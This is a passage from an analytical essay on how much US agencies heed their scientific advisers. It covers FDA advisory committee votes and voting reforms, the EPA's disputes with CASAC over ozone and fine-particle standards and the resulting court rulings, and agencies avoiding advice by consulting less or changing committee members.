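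Some testimony supports the reputation account. Robert Califf, who led the FDA under President Biden, told a group of nonprofit leaders that he disliked the criticism the agency received for approving products against a committee's vote, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*. The fund campaigns for stricter approval standards, and this is its own account of a private meeting. If it is accurate, overriding advice brought criticism that bothered the head of the agency, though the FDA evidently still did it sometimes.

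Evidence from Medicare suggests that an agency may use advice for information and not only for protection. Lavertu, Walters and Weimer (2012), in *Scientific expertise and the balance of political interests*, studied the committee that advises Medicare on which treatments to cover. They found that the experts' votes from 2005 to 2009 correlated with the agency's coverage decisions, and that guest experts' votes seemed to matter most when the committee disagreed. This fits an agency that wants to learn from specialists when the answer is unclear, since one that wanted only protection should care about the vote total, whoever cast the votes. But the evidence is correlational, and the guests may simply have been better at reaching the conclusion that Medicare's staff had already reached.

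It is also unclear how much a committee can tell the FDA that its staff do not know. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) fit a model to meetings from 2007 to 2020. In the model, members learn about a product from the answers that the company and the FDA's own scientists give them, so the committee mainly adds judgment. They estimate that cutting the discussion short would make recommendations considerably less accurate. They put the chance of a correct recommendation above 80% for seven of the 15 committees and below 50% for four. Good advice may be more persuasive, but these estimates measure the quality of the advice, not whether the agency acts on it.

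### What the reviewers thought beforehand

Comparing the reviewers' earlier opinion with the vote and the outcome would come closest to measuring influence. The FDA publishes much of the information needed in its briefing papers, but none of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues found makes this comparison, so for now the only evidence comes from individual cases.

The FDA's rejection of deramiocel is a typical case of agreement. A study would count it as advice followed, but the reviewers' briefing papers had pointed to rejection before the advisers voted.

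The FDA at first declined to review Moderna's flu vaccine and later approved it after a unanimous committee vote. The vote may have helped to settle the approval, but it cannot explain why the FDA agreed to review the vaccine, because the agency must have decided that before it consulted the committee.

"The agency's opinion" is ambiguous in the case of the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* recounts that the FDA's scientific staff and the committee both opposed approval. According to Forrest and colleagues, the head of the drug centre overruled the staff after raising the concern that a rejection could threaten the company's finances. Researchers would need to record both the staff's opinion and the head's, because a study that used only the staff's as its baseline would find that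 the committee had agreed with the agency, while one that used only the head's would find that the committee had failed to persuade it.

### The question and the answer

The FDA can shape the advice it gets because it writes the questions. In September 2021 it asked its vaccine committee about a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for everyone aged 16 or over, and the committee voted no. The agency then added a question that was not on the agenda, about people aged 65 or over and those at high risk, according to RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*. The committee's refusal seems to have narrowed the proposal on the spot, which would be fairly direct influence, although one could also describe the agency as asking again until it got a better answer. A study that recorded only one of the two votes would miss this change in the proposal.

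The aducanumab case shows how the wording can make a vote irrelevant. Pink Sheet reported that FDA officials later told congressional investigators they had granted the drug accelerated approval after telling the committee they were not considering that route. The officials also said they had used data from several drug programmes that were not available when the committee met.

When a committee voted more than once on a new drug at the same meeting, Daval and colleagues counted the result as positive if any vote favoured approval for some use. They note that many questions did not specify a use, so they could not systematically check whether the FDA had approved the drug for the patients the committee intended. Advice that led to a narrower label would therefore be easy to overlook. Canen and Iaryczower cite a federal database showing that the FDA fully followed 84% of its committees' recommendations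 and partly followed another 10%, and some of the committees' influence may be in that 10%.

Members seldom object to giving a yes-or-no answer. In *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) read cancer advisers' explanations for 990 votes between 2008 and 2022. Only 92 (9.3%) expressed difficulty in deciding. One member said "It was 51-49 in my head", and another wanted a drug approved but balked at the question of whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

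The wording of the question did make a difference. Greenberg and colleagues estimate that about 4% of votes were difficult when the question was whether to approve the drug, 9% when it was about benefits and risks, and 19% when it was whether to withdraw an approved use. They conclude that yes-or-no votes usually capture what members think. That seems mostly right, though members who have just voted in public may not want to sound undecided.

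### How the members vote

Until July 2007, FDA advisers voted aloud, one after another, and could add remarks. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, examined 737 such votes from 13 meetings. At a meeting in February 2005, 17 of 32 members supported the sale of the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn the year before. But one of the 17 added "only for children" and another wanted a lower dose. Urfalino and Costa argue that four of the 17 were answering a different question from the one the FDA had asked. Without those four votes, there would have been no majority in favour.

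The FDA had worried that early votes were swaying later ones. Since the reform, members have voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, found that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the reform. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) estimates that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of sequential votes were cases of herding.

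*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* instead attributes most of the fall in unanimity to better discussion. Members who can no longer hear their colleagues' reasons during the vote have to ask for them beforehand, and the transcripts show that after 2007 they asked one another more questions and covered more topics. Once the analysis accounted for the range of topics, the direct effect of the voting rule was no longer distinguishable from zero. An older study of a panel on heart devices, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, found that members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, which also fits poorly with simple herding.

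After the reform, the FDA was less likely to withdraw the drugs that committees had recommended, or to add its most serious warnings to them. The voting rule may not be the only reason. Urfalino and Costa note that the FDA tightened its rules on members' financial conflicts at about the same time. Moffitt found fewer safety problems with drugs whose committees had no members with such conflicts, though the sample was small.

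The reform could in principle help to measure influence, because it changed how committees voted without changing the drugs. If the FDA tends to follow its committees' advice, a shift in their votes should have shifted its decisions. The share of drugs that committees recommended and the share that the FDA eventually approved both rose slightly after 2007, but a run of better drugs would have had the same effect. The reform also seems to have split unanimous votes more often than it reversed them, which would leave little change in the advice for the FDA to respond to.

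### A study that could settle it

The cheapest useful study would use the existing briefing papers. Researchers who did not know the outcomes would grade the reviewers' opinion of each drug as favourable, unfavourable or neutral, then look at the cases in which the committee voted the other way. The advisers probably have a good deal of influence if the FDA usually sided with the committee in those cases, and probably little if it usually sided with its reviewers.

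This would work only where the reviewers' opinion is visible. As head of the FDA's cancer centre, Richard Pazdur wanted the agency and the company to share a single briefing paper at cancer meetings, according to Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint*. Caleb Alexander, a former FDA adviser, called this risky after the experience with aducanumab. Joint papers would also make it harder to find out later what the reviewers had thought on their own.

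An experiment would be more convincing. Both the reviewers and the official who will make the decision would write down and seal a provisional decision on each difficult application. The agency would then send a randomly chosen half of the applications to a committee and decide the rest without one. The second group would show how often officials change their minds without advice. The difference between the two groups in the share of changed decisions would be the effect of consulting a committee. Comparing approval rates instead could miss this effect, because a committee that persuaded the agency to approve some drugs and reject others could change many decisions without changing the approval rate.

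The experiment would not measure the effect of expecting criticism, because reviewers who knew that a committee might see their work could improve it before sealing their opinion. It also would not separate persuasion from fear of embarrassment. Separating them would require some committees to advise in private, which the Federal Advisory Committee Act makes difficult.

The main obstacle to the experiment is the small number of cases. Suppose officials change 10% of their provisional decisions without a committee and 25% with one. Researchers would need about 100 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Committees cast only seven votes in 2025, and at that rate the experiment would take about 14 years.

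## What happens when an agency must explain why it rejected its scientists' advice?

Having to explain why it rejected advice makes an agency defend its decision more carefully, but seldom makes it change the decision. The best evidence comes from the EPA, which can reject recommendations on air quality standards from the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) only if it gives its reasons. A court can find those reasons inadequate. Since 2009, judges have sent back four decisions to reject the committee's advice, and the EPA then changed only one of them in the way the committee had originally wanted.

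### The committee and the statute

Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) in 1977. An earlier committee had advised the government on the same subject without statutory authority. The Congressional Research Service quotes Lippmann, a former CASAC chair, as saying that the EPA "did not necessarily feel obliged" to follow that committee's advice. The EPA eventually abolished the earlier committee over its members' objections.

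The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits on the concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air. Primary standards protect human health, and secondary standards protect what the Act calls public welfare, which includes crops, forests and visibility. The Administrator, who heads the EPA, must judge what primary standard is "requisite" to protect health with an adequate margin of safety. The Supreme Court has interpreted "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, and it bars the EPA from considering the cost of a standard when setting it.

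The Administrator appoints CASAC's seven members, and larger panels of specialists help them with each pollutant. Every five years the committee is supposed to review the standards and recommend any changes. Under the D.C. Circuit's *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the EPA must then summarise the committee's advice in its proposed rule and, if the proposal "differs in any important respect" from that advice, explain why. The final rule needs a similar explanation. Opponents can then challenge the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears all challenges to these national standards.

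Some of the committee's influence comes well before the Administrator chooses a standard. For nearly 30 years, according to the Congressional Research Service, EPA staff revised their scientific and policy papers until CASAC was satisfied and issued a "closure letter". The committee then left the choice of standard to the Administrator. It could therefore change the agency's account of the science in ways that we could not detect by comparing its recommendations with the final standards.

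In 2006 CASAC broke with this habit by writing to the Administrator after he had proposed new standards for particles, and again after he had issued them, to object that they did not protect health adequately. That December the EPA ended the committee's role in approving the staff's policy paper and gave political appointees a part in the early stages of each review. The EPA's stated reason was to speed up the reviews, which did usually run late. But officials would have had less reason to remove the committee's approval if it had never constrained them. The committee later regained a role in reviewing drafts. According to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), the EPA stated on its website in 2019 that CASAC reviewed drafts of all the main documents.

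### How often the EPA stayed within the range

The table compares CASAC's advice with the primary standards the EPA set. The figures for fine particles, which are at most 2.5 micrometres across, are annual limits in micrograms per cubic metre, and the ozone figures are eight-hour limits in parts per million.

| Decision | CASAC's advice | EPA's standard | Within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, 2006 | 13–14 | 15 | No |
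| Ozone, 2008 | 0.060–0.070 | 0.075 | No |
| Fine particles, 2013 | 11–13 | 12 | Yes |
| Ozone, 2015 | 0.060–0.070 | 0.070 | Yes, at the top |
| Fine particles, 2020 | Divided between keeping 12 and going lower | 12 | No agreed range |
| Ozone, 2020 | Divided over whether 0.070 was protective enough | 0.070 | No agreed range |
| Fine particles, 2024 | 8–10 (majority), 10–11 (minority) | 9 | Yes, the majority's |

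CASAC's own range in 2006 was 13 to 14. It sometimes appears as 12 to 14 because the D.C. Circuit's *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009) gives a single range for CASAC and the medical groups that agreed with it.

In five of these seven decisions, the committee or a majority of it recommended a range, and the EPA chose a value within that range three times. That is an agreement rate of 60%, but with so few cases it is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Stephen Johnson was Administrator both times the EPA went outside the range, so those decisions may reflect his views more than the agency's habits.

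The count also depends on what we compare. In its 2006 rule, the EPA rejected the committee's advice on the annual limit for fine particles and left it at 15. In the same rule, it accepted the advice on the daily limit, cutting it from 65 to 35, which was within the committee's range of 30 to 35.

An agency that sets a standard outside its scientists' recommended range may still have been influenced by their advice. Because of rounding, the ozone standard of 0.08 that the EPA replaced in 2008 was in practice 0.084. By moving to 0.075, the agency went about two thirds of the way from there to the top of CASAC's range. When industry groups and Mississippi argued that even this was too strict, the court cited the committee's unanimous view that there was "no scientific justification" for keeping the old standard. We don't know how far the EPA would have gone without the committee, but recording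 the 2008 decision simply as an override leaves out both the move toward the committee's range and the court's use of its advice.

The two decisions of 2020 raise a different problem. The duty to explain constrains an agency much less when its advisory committee is divided, because the committee then gives it reasons for either choice. On fine particles, some members of CASAC thought the evidence of harm below the existing limit was too uncertain to justify a change, while others pointed to new studies that had found harm at lower concentrations. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), the Administrator kept the limit and gave reasons much like those of the members who agreed with him. An Administrator who chooses the members can make such a division more likely.

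No court has ruled on the 2020 particle decision. Several groups challenged it, but the EPA, under a new president, asked the judges to pause the case while it reconsidered the decision. The case was still on hold more than five years later.

### Why the court rejected the 2006 particle standard

In 2006 the EPA kept the annual limit on fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, although CASAC, the EPA's own staff and several medical groups wanted a lower one. States and environmental groups sued, and in February 2009 the D.C. Circuit sent the standard back to the agency.

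The judges said they give an "extreme degree of deference" to the EPA's reading of scientific data. But they found that the agency had not adequately explained why an annual limit of 15 was enough, given the risks of short-term exposure and the evidence that long-term exposure causes illness as well as death. It also had not shown that the limit would protect vulnerable groups with an adequate margin of safety. The judges did not say that 15 was too high, or that 13 or 14 would have been right. According to the law firm McGuireWoods' *DC Circuit Remands USEPA's 2006 PM2.5 NAAQS*, the court criticised the EPA for disregarding its staff and CASAC and found that it had not justified doing so.

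The court also rejected the secondary standard for fine particles, which is meant to protect visibility. CASAC had objected to making it identical to the primary standard. The judges let the EPA abolish the annual limit on coarse particles, a step the committee supported. The rulings did not always match CASAC's advice, because the court also upheld the rest of the coarse-particle rule, parts of which CASAC had criticised. But the EPA lost on the two fine-particle issues where its scientific advisers had most plainly disagreed with it.

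Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009), a commentary on the ruling, observes that the views of independent advisers and career staff carry weight in court even after political officials have overridden them. I find the influence of the two groups hard to separate here, since CASAC's objections might have counted for less if the staff had sided with the Administrator.

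### Why the 2008 ozone standard survived

The EPA's 2008 override of its advisers on ozone looked at least as blatant. All 23 members of CASAC's ozone panel had recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, and in 2007 the committee repeated that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070. The EPA chose 0.075, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that choice in July 2013.

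One reason is that the EPA discussed each type of evidence this time and explained why it trusted the results less at lower concentrations. The most direct evidence came from two laboratory experiments by William Adams, each exposing 30 volunteers to ozone. At 0.06 parts per million, at most six of them lost a tenth or more of their lung function. One of CASAC's own advisers called the number of data points "pitiful", and another suspected that the losses were normal variation. The agency also considered asthmatics, children and other sensitive groups throughout, which it had failed to do for particles in 2006.

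The other reason is CASAC's advice. The judges said that if the EPA disagrees with CASAC's science, it must give a sound scientific reason. If it accepts the science but prefers a different limit, it may give policy reasons instead, and a court will defer to those much more readily.

So it mattered what CASAC meant by its advice about 0.070. The committee might have meant that people would probably suffer harm at that concentration, which is a scientific conclusion, or that a limit above 0.070 would leave too small a margin of safety, which is partly a judgement about how cautious to be. It never said which, and it had acknowledged scientific uncertainty about the level that would fully protect health. The court therefore treated the dispute as a disagreement between two policy judgements and deferred to the EPA's.

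The EPA came close to losing, and a sentence or two from CASAC might have changed the outcome. The agency had referred only in general terms to declining certainty below 0.075 and had made no specific finding about 0.070. The judges wrote that if the committee had concluded that harm was likely at 0.070, the EPA's failure to justify its doubts "would be unacceptable".

### Separating the science from the policy

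In the next ozone review, CASAC separated its scientific findings from its policy advice. It told the EPA in 2014 that the science supported a limit anywhere from 0.060 to 0.070. As policy advice, it recommended going below 0.070 because the top of the range left little margin of safety. The EPA set the limit at 0.070.

Environmental groups argued that the EPA had not explained why it rejected the second piece of advice. In August 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld the primary standard in *Murray Energy Corporation v. EPA* (2019). According to a summary by the consultancy MJB&A (2019), the judges stressed that the advice to go below 0.070 was policy advice rather than scientific advice, and that the EPA had reasonably explained its choice.

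Clear labels therefore give a committee more influence through its scientific conclusions but less through the rest of its advice. The EPA's choice of 0.070 may be the best sign of influence in the record, because an agency that wanted the loosest limit it could defend would choose the highest figure its advisers' science supported, as the EPA did. But this is only one case, and the administration had changed since 2008, perhaps bringing a different view of ozone.

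### What the EPA did after losing

In these three lawsuits, the court reviewed six decisions in which the EPA had departed from CASAC's advice:

| Decision | Ruling | What the EPA did next |
|---|---|---|
| Annual limit on fine particles, 2006 | Sent back, 2009 | Cut the limit from 15 to 12 in 2013 |
| Fine particles and visibility, 2006 | Sent back, 2009 | Kept the limit, with new reasons |
| Ozone and health, 2008 | Upheld, 2013 | – |
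| Ozone and plants, 2008 | Sent back, 2013 | Lowered the limit in 2015 but kept its form |
| Ozone and health, 2015 | Upheld, 2019 | – |
| Ozone and plants, 2015 | Sent back, 2019 | Kept the limit in 2020, with new reasons |

The EPA lost four of the six disputes even though judges say they defer heavily to it, so the duty to explain is a real legal risk. But these are disputes that somebody thought worth taking to court, and the EPA's failure to specify the protection that plants needed breached the Act regardless of the duty to explain.

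The dispute over ozone's effects on plants shows that a victory in court can achieve little. CASAC wanted a standard that added up ozone exposure over a growing season, because cumulative exposure harms plants. In 2008 the EPA agreed that this was the most biologically relevant measure but used the eight-hour health standard instead. It justified this by comparing the health standard with a single seasonal limit of 21 ppm-hours, although CASAC had recommended a limit between 7 and 15. The court sent the standard back. In 2015 the EPA again made the plant and health standards identical, and the court sent the plant standard back again. According to Legal Planet's *Clearing the Air* (2019), the judges accepted the agency's reasons for departing from CASAC's advice on one point but not on others. In 2020 the EPA kept the standard again, this time with the agreement of CASAC, whose members were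 almost all new.

The annual limit on fine particles is the one success, but the court's role in it is uncertain. Almost four years passed between the ruling and the new limit. A new president had taken office, new studies had appeared, and the Act required another review anyway. The ruling probably made it harder to keep the limit at 15, but the EPA might well have lowered it without the ruling.

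Losing in court also hurts the agency less than one might expect. When a standard may be too weak, striking it down would leave people with less protection, so the judges leave it in force while the EPA reconsiders. The limit of 15 stayed in force for years after the court found its justification inadequate. In the rule for when an override is worthwhile, the penalty for setting too weak a standard is therefore often just a delayed order to write a better explanation.

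### The 2024 particle standard

Advice an agency has accepted can also help a rule survive. When CASAC reviewed the fine-particle standard for the 2024 rule, every member agreed that the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic meter was too high. Most members had joined since the previous review, but two had served in both, and one of them had previously wanted to keep the limit. The EPA lowered it to 9, and industry groups and a coalition of states sued.

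The agency defended its rule until President Trump's new Administrator took over. In November 2025 it asked the court to strike the rule down. On June 26, 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously refused. The court listed CASAC's unanimous recommendation among the reasons that justified the change from 2020, along with new studies and a fresh look at the old ones. But CASAC's advice did not decide the case. Most of the opinion concerns whether the EPA may revise a standard ahead of the five-year schedule without a "thorough review", and whether it should have considered costs.

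*D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes the decision as a refusal to let the government change a regulation without a valid administrative procedure. That procedure would require the EPA to explain any important departure from CASAC's advice if it weakened the standard through an ordinary rule. The EPA would not have had to give this explanation if the court had struck the standard down.

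The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked the Supreme Court in August to review the decision, according to Chemnick (2026) in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*. Kentucky, West Virginia and other states also want the Court to review it. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* argues that early revisions without a thorough review give changing policy views too much weight. Asking for Supreme Court review does not suspend the standard. A district court has ordered the EPA to decide by February 6, 2027 which areas of the country fail to meet it, according to the same petition.

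### The Science Advisory Board

The EPA's general Science Advisory Board advises the same agency as CASAC, but its advice has less legal force. A 1977 law told the board to review the science behind air quality standards, which overlapped with CASAC's work, so the EPA made CASAC part of the board, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to explain itself only when it departs from the advice of CASAC or the National Academy of Sciences. When the EPA departs from the board's advice on other subjects, it faces only the general requirement that its rules be reasonable and that it answer significant comments.

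The board can nevertheless change what the agency writes. In June 2015 the EPA published a draft assessment of hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which releases oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock. The draft's most quoted statement was that the agency had found no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts" on drinking water. In August 2016 the board replied that the EPA had not supported this conclusion with numbers. Four members of the board's panel disagreed and thought the statement was clear enough. The final assessment, published that December, dropped the phrase. It concluded that fracking can affect drinking water in some circumstances, and that the data were too patchy to estimate how often this happens nationally.

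This is better evidence of influence than a high agreement rate, because we can see the agency's position before and after the advice. The EPA had published one conclusion, its advisers attacked it, and the agency withdrew it. The board may not deserve all the credit, since environmental groups and people living near wells had also attacked the sentence. Some of the EPA's own scientists may have disliked it too, in which case the board strengthened one side of an internal argument. Dropping the phrase embarrassed the agency a little, but it did not require anyone to drill differently, because the assessment was a report and not a regulation.

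The board had less success with regulations. At the end of 2019 it released draft comments criticising several of the EPA's most important proposals, even though the Trump administration had appointed most of its members. One proposal reduced the range of streams and wetlands that federal law protects. The board objected that this ignored established evidence of how such waters connect to larger rivers. The EPA issued the final rule in January 2020, before the board had finished its comments, and kept the approach the board had criticised. The agency argued that science alone cannot settle where federal authority ends.

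Two other proposals did change. The EPA had planned to freeze fuel-economy and emissions requirements for new cars, and the board found serious weaknesses in the economic modelling. The final rule of March 2020 tightened the requirements by 1.5% a year, far less than the previous rule had required. The agency had also proposed to disregard studies whose underlying data were not public, but the final version gave them less weight instead. Both changes were in line with the board's criticism, but states, scientists and some carmakers had made similar objections, and neither rule resolved the board's main concerns.

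The comparison gives only modest support to the idea that CASAC does better than the board because it has legal backing. The board got its way on the wording of a report but largely failed to change rules that the administration cared about. CASAC has also failed to change such rules, but its objections at least gave opponents a specific ground on which to sue.

### Whose judgement should decide?

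The strongest defence of an Administrator who overrides CASAC is that choosing a standard is a matter of policy rather than science. The EPA made this argument in 2008, when it called the choice of an ozone limit a "public health policy judgment entrusted to the Administrator". Scientists know of no concentration of ozone or fine particles below which everyone is safe, so any limit above zero leaves some risk. Research can estimate how many more people would fall ill at 0.075 than at 0.070, but whether preventing those illnesses is "requisite" depends on how much risk a society should tolerate. Voters can hold the Administrator accountable for that judgment by removing the president who made the appointment, but they have no such power over the professors on CASAC.

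Choosing a standard seems to involve values as well as evidence, which would also explain why CASAC's members disagree among themselves. In the review that led to the 2024 standard, the majority and the minority looked at the same studies of fine particles, weighed them differently and recommended different ranges. If the choice involves values, an agency that overrides its scientists has not always failed to listen to them, and we should not want it to agree with them every time.

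But the EPA has sometimes used this argument to defend more than it can justify. The strength of the evidence of harm at 0.070 is a scientific question, as the D.C. Circuit pointed out, and winning an election does not help anyone answer it. The Act also forbids the Administrator to weigh costs, the value judgement most people would expect a politician to make. An official who privately thinks a stricter limit is too expensive therefore has a reason to say that the science is too uncertain.

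A duty to explain makes this kind of evasion harder if the advisers have been precise. Suppose CASAC states that a limit of 0.075 would leave asthmatic children with a particular loss of lung function. If the Administrator disputes the finding, he or she must give scientific reasons that a court would accept. The law also allows the Administrator to accept the finding but say that the harm is not serious enough to justify a lower limit. Few politicians would want to say that in public, but voters are supposed to hold them accountable for that judgement.

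## Can an agency avoid unwelcome advice by not asking or by changing the members?

An agency can usually avoid unwelcome advice, either by not asking for it or by changing who gives it, and American law does little to prevent this. The FDA brought fewer and fewer questions to its drug committees during the 2010s, and no drug applications between July 2025 and April 2026. The EPA dismissed its two main scientific committees in 2021 and again in 2025. In June 2025 the health secretary replaced every member of the committee that advises the government on vaccines.

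An agency's agreement rate covers only the questions it put to its advisers. Suppose an agency decides 100 cases and would disagree with its advisers in 20 of them. If it consulted them every time, its agreement rate would be 80%. If it correctly predicts ten of the disagreements and decides those cases without asking, it will agree with its advisers in 80 of the remaining 90 cases, or 89%. The agency then appears to listen more, even though its decisions are the same.

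### Fewer questions for the drug committees

Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of the FDA's drug committees in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Meetings on whether to approve a new drug fell from 26 to 8, which accounts for more than half of the decline. An earlier study they cite found that committees reviewed about 55% of new drugs before approval in 2010, and 6% in 2021. By then, the FDA's high rate of agreement with its committees applied to only a small fraction of its decisions on new drugs.

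The FDA's rate of agreement with its advisory committees neither rose nor fell as meetings became rarer. It should have risen if the agency had been dropping the meetings at which it expected to hear "no", and fallen if it had been dropping the easy cases, because hard cases produce more disagreement. The rate therefore gives little support to either explanation, though the agency may have been doing some of both. Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have become more selective because meetings take so much preparation, or may have relied more on its own reviewers. They doubt that the pandemic explains much, since committees could meet online.

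The FDA's decision not to consult its vaccine committee about COVID-19 boosters is easier to interpret. In 2021, the committee rejected a third dose of Pfizer's vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the agency authorised one without going back to it. New data may have justified the decision, but officials also had good reason to expect another awkward meeting. When the agency later approved boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting the committee, the surgeon Marty Makary called it "a slap in the face to science", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Soon after Makary became FDA commissioner in 2025, the agency held advisory meetings even less often.

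Congress had tried to prevent this by requiring the agency, before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, to refer it to a committee or summarise its reasons for not doing so. The agency's draft guidance to staff explained this requirement and added that they should generally refer any matter that was controversial, was of great public interest or needed special expertise (FDA, 2008). Many new drugs seem to meet at least one of these tests, yet the share that went to a committee fell to 6%.

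An agency seems much less constrained by having to explain why it did not ask for advice than by having to explain why it rejected advice. The EPA has to defend its air quality standards against a specific recommendation, and opponents can show a court where the standards differ from it. When the FDA does not consult an advisory committee, there is no recommendation to compare its reasons with. If the FDA approves the drug, the company is also very unlikely to sue.

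### The retreat of 2025

Estimates of the drop in 2025 depend on what one counts. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that FDA committees of all kinds held 14 meetings that year, down from 38 in 2024. Genevieve Kanter calculated that meetings about drugs fell by 72%. The bank Jefferies found a smaller decline, counting seven committee votes in 2025 compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. It seems to have counted applications rather than sessions, since the cancer committee considered four applications at one session in May.

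A hiring freeze had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases discussed at that session, and an insider described the result to BioSpace as "absolute chaos". In April the health department had also fired most of the staff who knew how to organise committee meetings. Some of the decline may therefore have happened because the agency could no longer run its committees properly, whatever its leaders thought of them.

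But some of its leaders did want fewer meetings. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then headed the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency "would like to get away" from having committees vote on individual drugs. He told KFF Health News that these meetings took a tremendous amount of work and were redundant now that the FDA was publishing its rejection letters. He wanted committees to consider broader questions instead, such as which outcomes muscular dystrophy trials should measure. In March 2026 another senior official, speaking anonymously to reporters, called committees costly and slow and complained that their members "do not do their homework".

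This case deserves more credit than its critics gave it. Preparing for a meeting is expensive for both the company and the agency, and the FDA's 2008 guidance had already told staff to reserve committees for important matters. Some FDA staff told Lawrence that the agency used to hold unnecessary meetings, for example to provide political cover. If the FDA would have made the same decision anyway in most cases, which is consistent with its agreement rate, much of this work achieved little. A committee could also have a wider influence by settling how to measure benefit in a disease, which could affect every later application for it, than by voting on a single drug.

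The argument about the letters is much weaker. A rejection letter explains a decision the agency has already made, so it cannot provide the information or the prospect of public criticism that might have changed that decision. Rejection letters also don't reveal approvals that outside experts would have opposed. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, made the first point to KFF Health News. Robert Califf, who had wanted fewer votes when he was commissioner, told the same outlet that it is extremely useful for FDA staff to hear what other experts think before deciding.

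Cost also doesn't explain why the FDA cancelled meetings after companies had prepared for them. Sydnexis, which makes a treatment for short-sightedness, told Lawrence that the FDA asked it in July 2025 to prepare for a September meeting. The company had spent millions of dollars on preparations by the time the FDA cancelled the meeting in August. The FDA rejected the drug in October.

Officials have a better point about conflicts of interest. Many patient and consumer representatives belong to advocacy groups, and *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites an estimate that 68% of patient advocacy organisations receive money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Direct financial ties are more common among the scientific members. But an agency can screen members more strictly for conflicts, and the FDA did less screening for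 the panels it began to use instead.

### Invited panels

In the summer of 2025 the FDA held public panels on hormone therapy for menopause and on antidepressants in pregnancy. Unlike members of the FDA's advisory committees, the panellists appeared only once, were not checked beforehand for conflicts of interest, and gave short talks instead of debating and voting on the agency's questions. Daval and Kesselheim wrote that many of the speakers seemed "handpicked" for views the agency's leaders already shared (Craven, 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*).

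Before the panel met, Makary already wanted to remove the most serious warnings from hormone products. In November 2025 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove them, and Makary said the change was based on the panel. A study of how often decisions match advice would count this as a match, although the panel probably did not change the decision.

The panels may be illegal. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers people who advise as a group, but not a collection of individuals. On its website, the FDA describes the panellists as offering individual recommendations, which Daval and Kesselheim see as an attempt to exploit that distinction. Kanter told Craven that most people who follow the FDA think the panels are probably unlawful, but she doubted that anyone had enough to gain from suing. Even a successful lawsuit might only force the FDA to screen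 its panellists and publish their papers.

### The partial return in 2026

The FDA went nine months without holding an advisory committee meeting on a drug application, until April 30, 2026. Its vaccine advisers met twice during that gap, but only to choose strains for seasonal vaccines. A consultant quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* warned that the causes of the gap, including the leaders' scepticism, remained.

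Meetings became more frequent over the summer. In late July the cell and gene therapy committee considered two products that the FDA had previously rejected, including Capricor's deramiocel, as Rao (2026) describes in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*. Nicole Verdun, who ran the FDA's office for such therapies, had scheduled a meeting on deramiocel in 2025, but her superior Vinay Prasad cancelled it, and the agency rejected the drug that July. The 2026 committee also voted against the drug. However, it was judging a larger trial that had not been part of the first application, so its vote does not show whether the cancelled meeting would have made a difference.

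By September the FDA's official position had changed completely. The agency called its committees a "cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for new members (FDA, 2026). It is hard to say how long this will last, because each new leader can start or stop consultation as long as it is optional. The drug centre had five directors in 2025, and their opinions of committees varied widely. Tidmarsh opposed them, while his successor, Richard Pazdur, who served for less than a month, supported them. In December Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

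### Choosing friendlier members

An agency that wants the credibility of a committee's approval may prefer to keep the committee and change its members. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new committee members, which career staff used to do.

In 2023 the FDA stopped specialised pharmacies from making four peptides because of safety concerns. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favours wider use of them. The committee that reviewed the restrictions was to include experts who promote peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*), and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that agency staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest. Fidler reported that in July 2026 a narrow majority voted to let pharmacies make all four. The close votes suggest that the committee was not a rubber stamp, but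 a few appointments could easily have decided the outcome.

The EPA has the longest record of such changes. In October 2017 it barred anyone who held one of its research grants from serving on its committees, saying that members should be independent of the agency. The bar mainly affected university scientists. It exempted state, tribal and local agencies with EPA grants, and it did not exclude scientists who worked for regulated companies.

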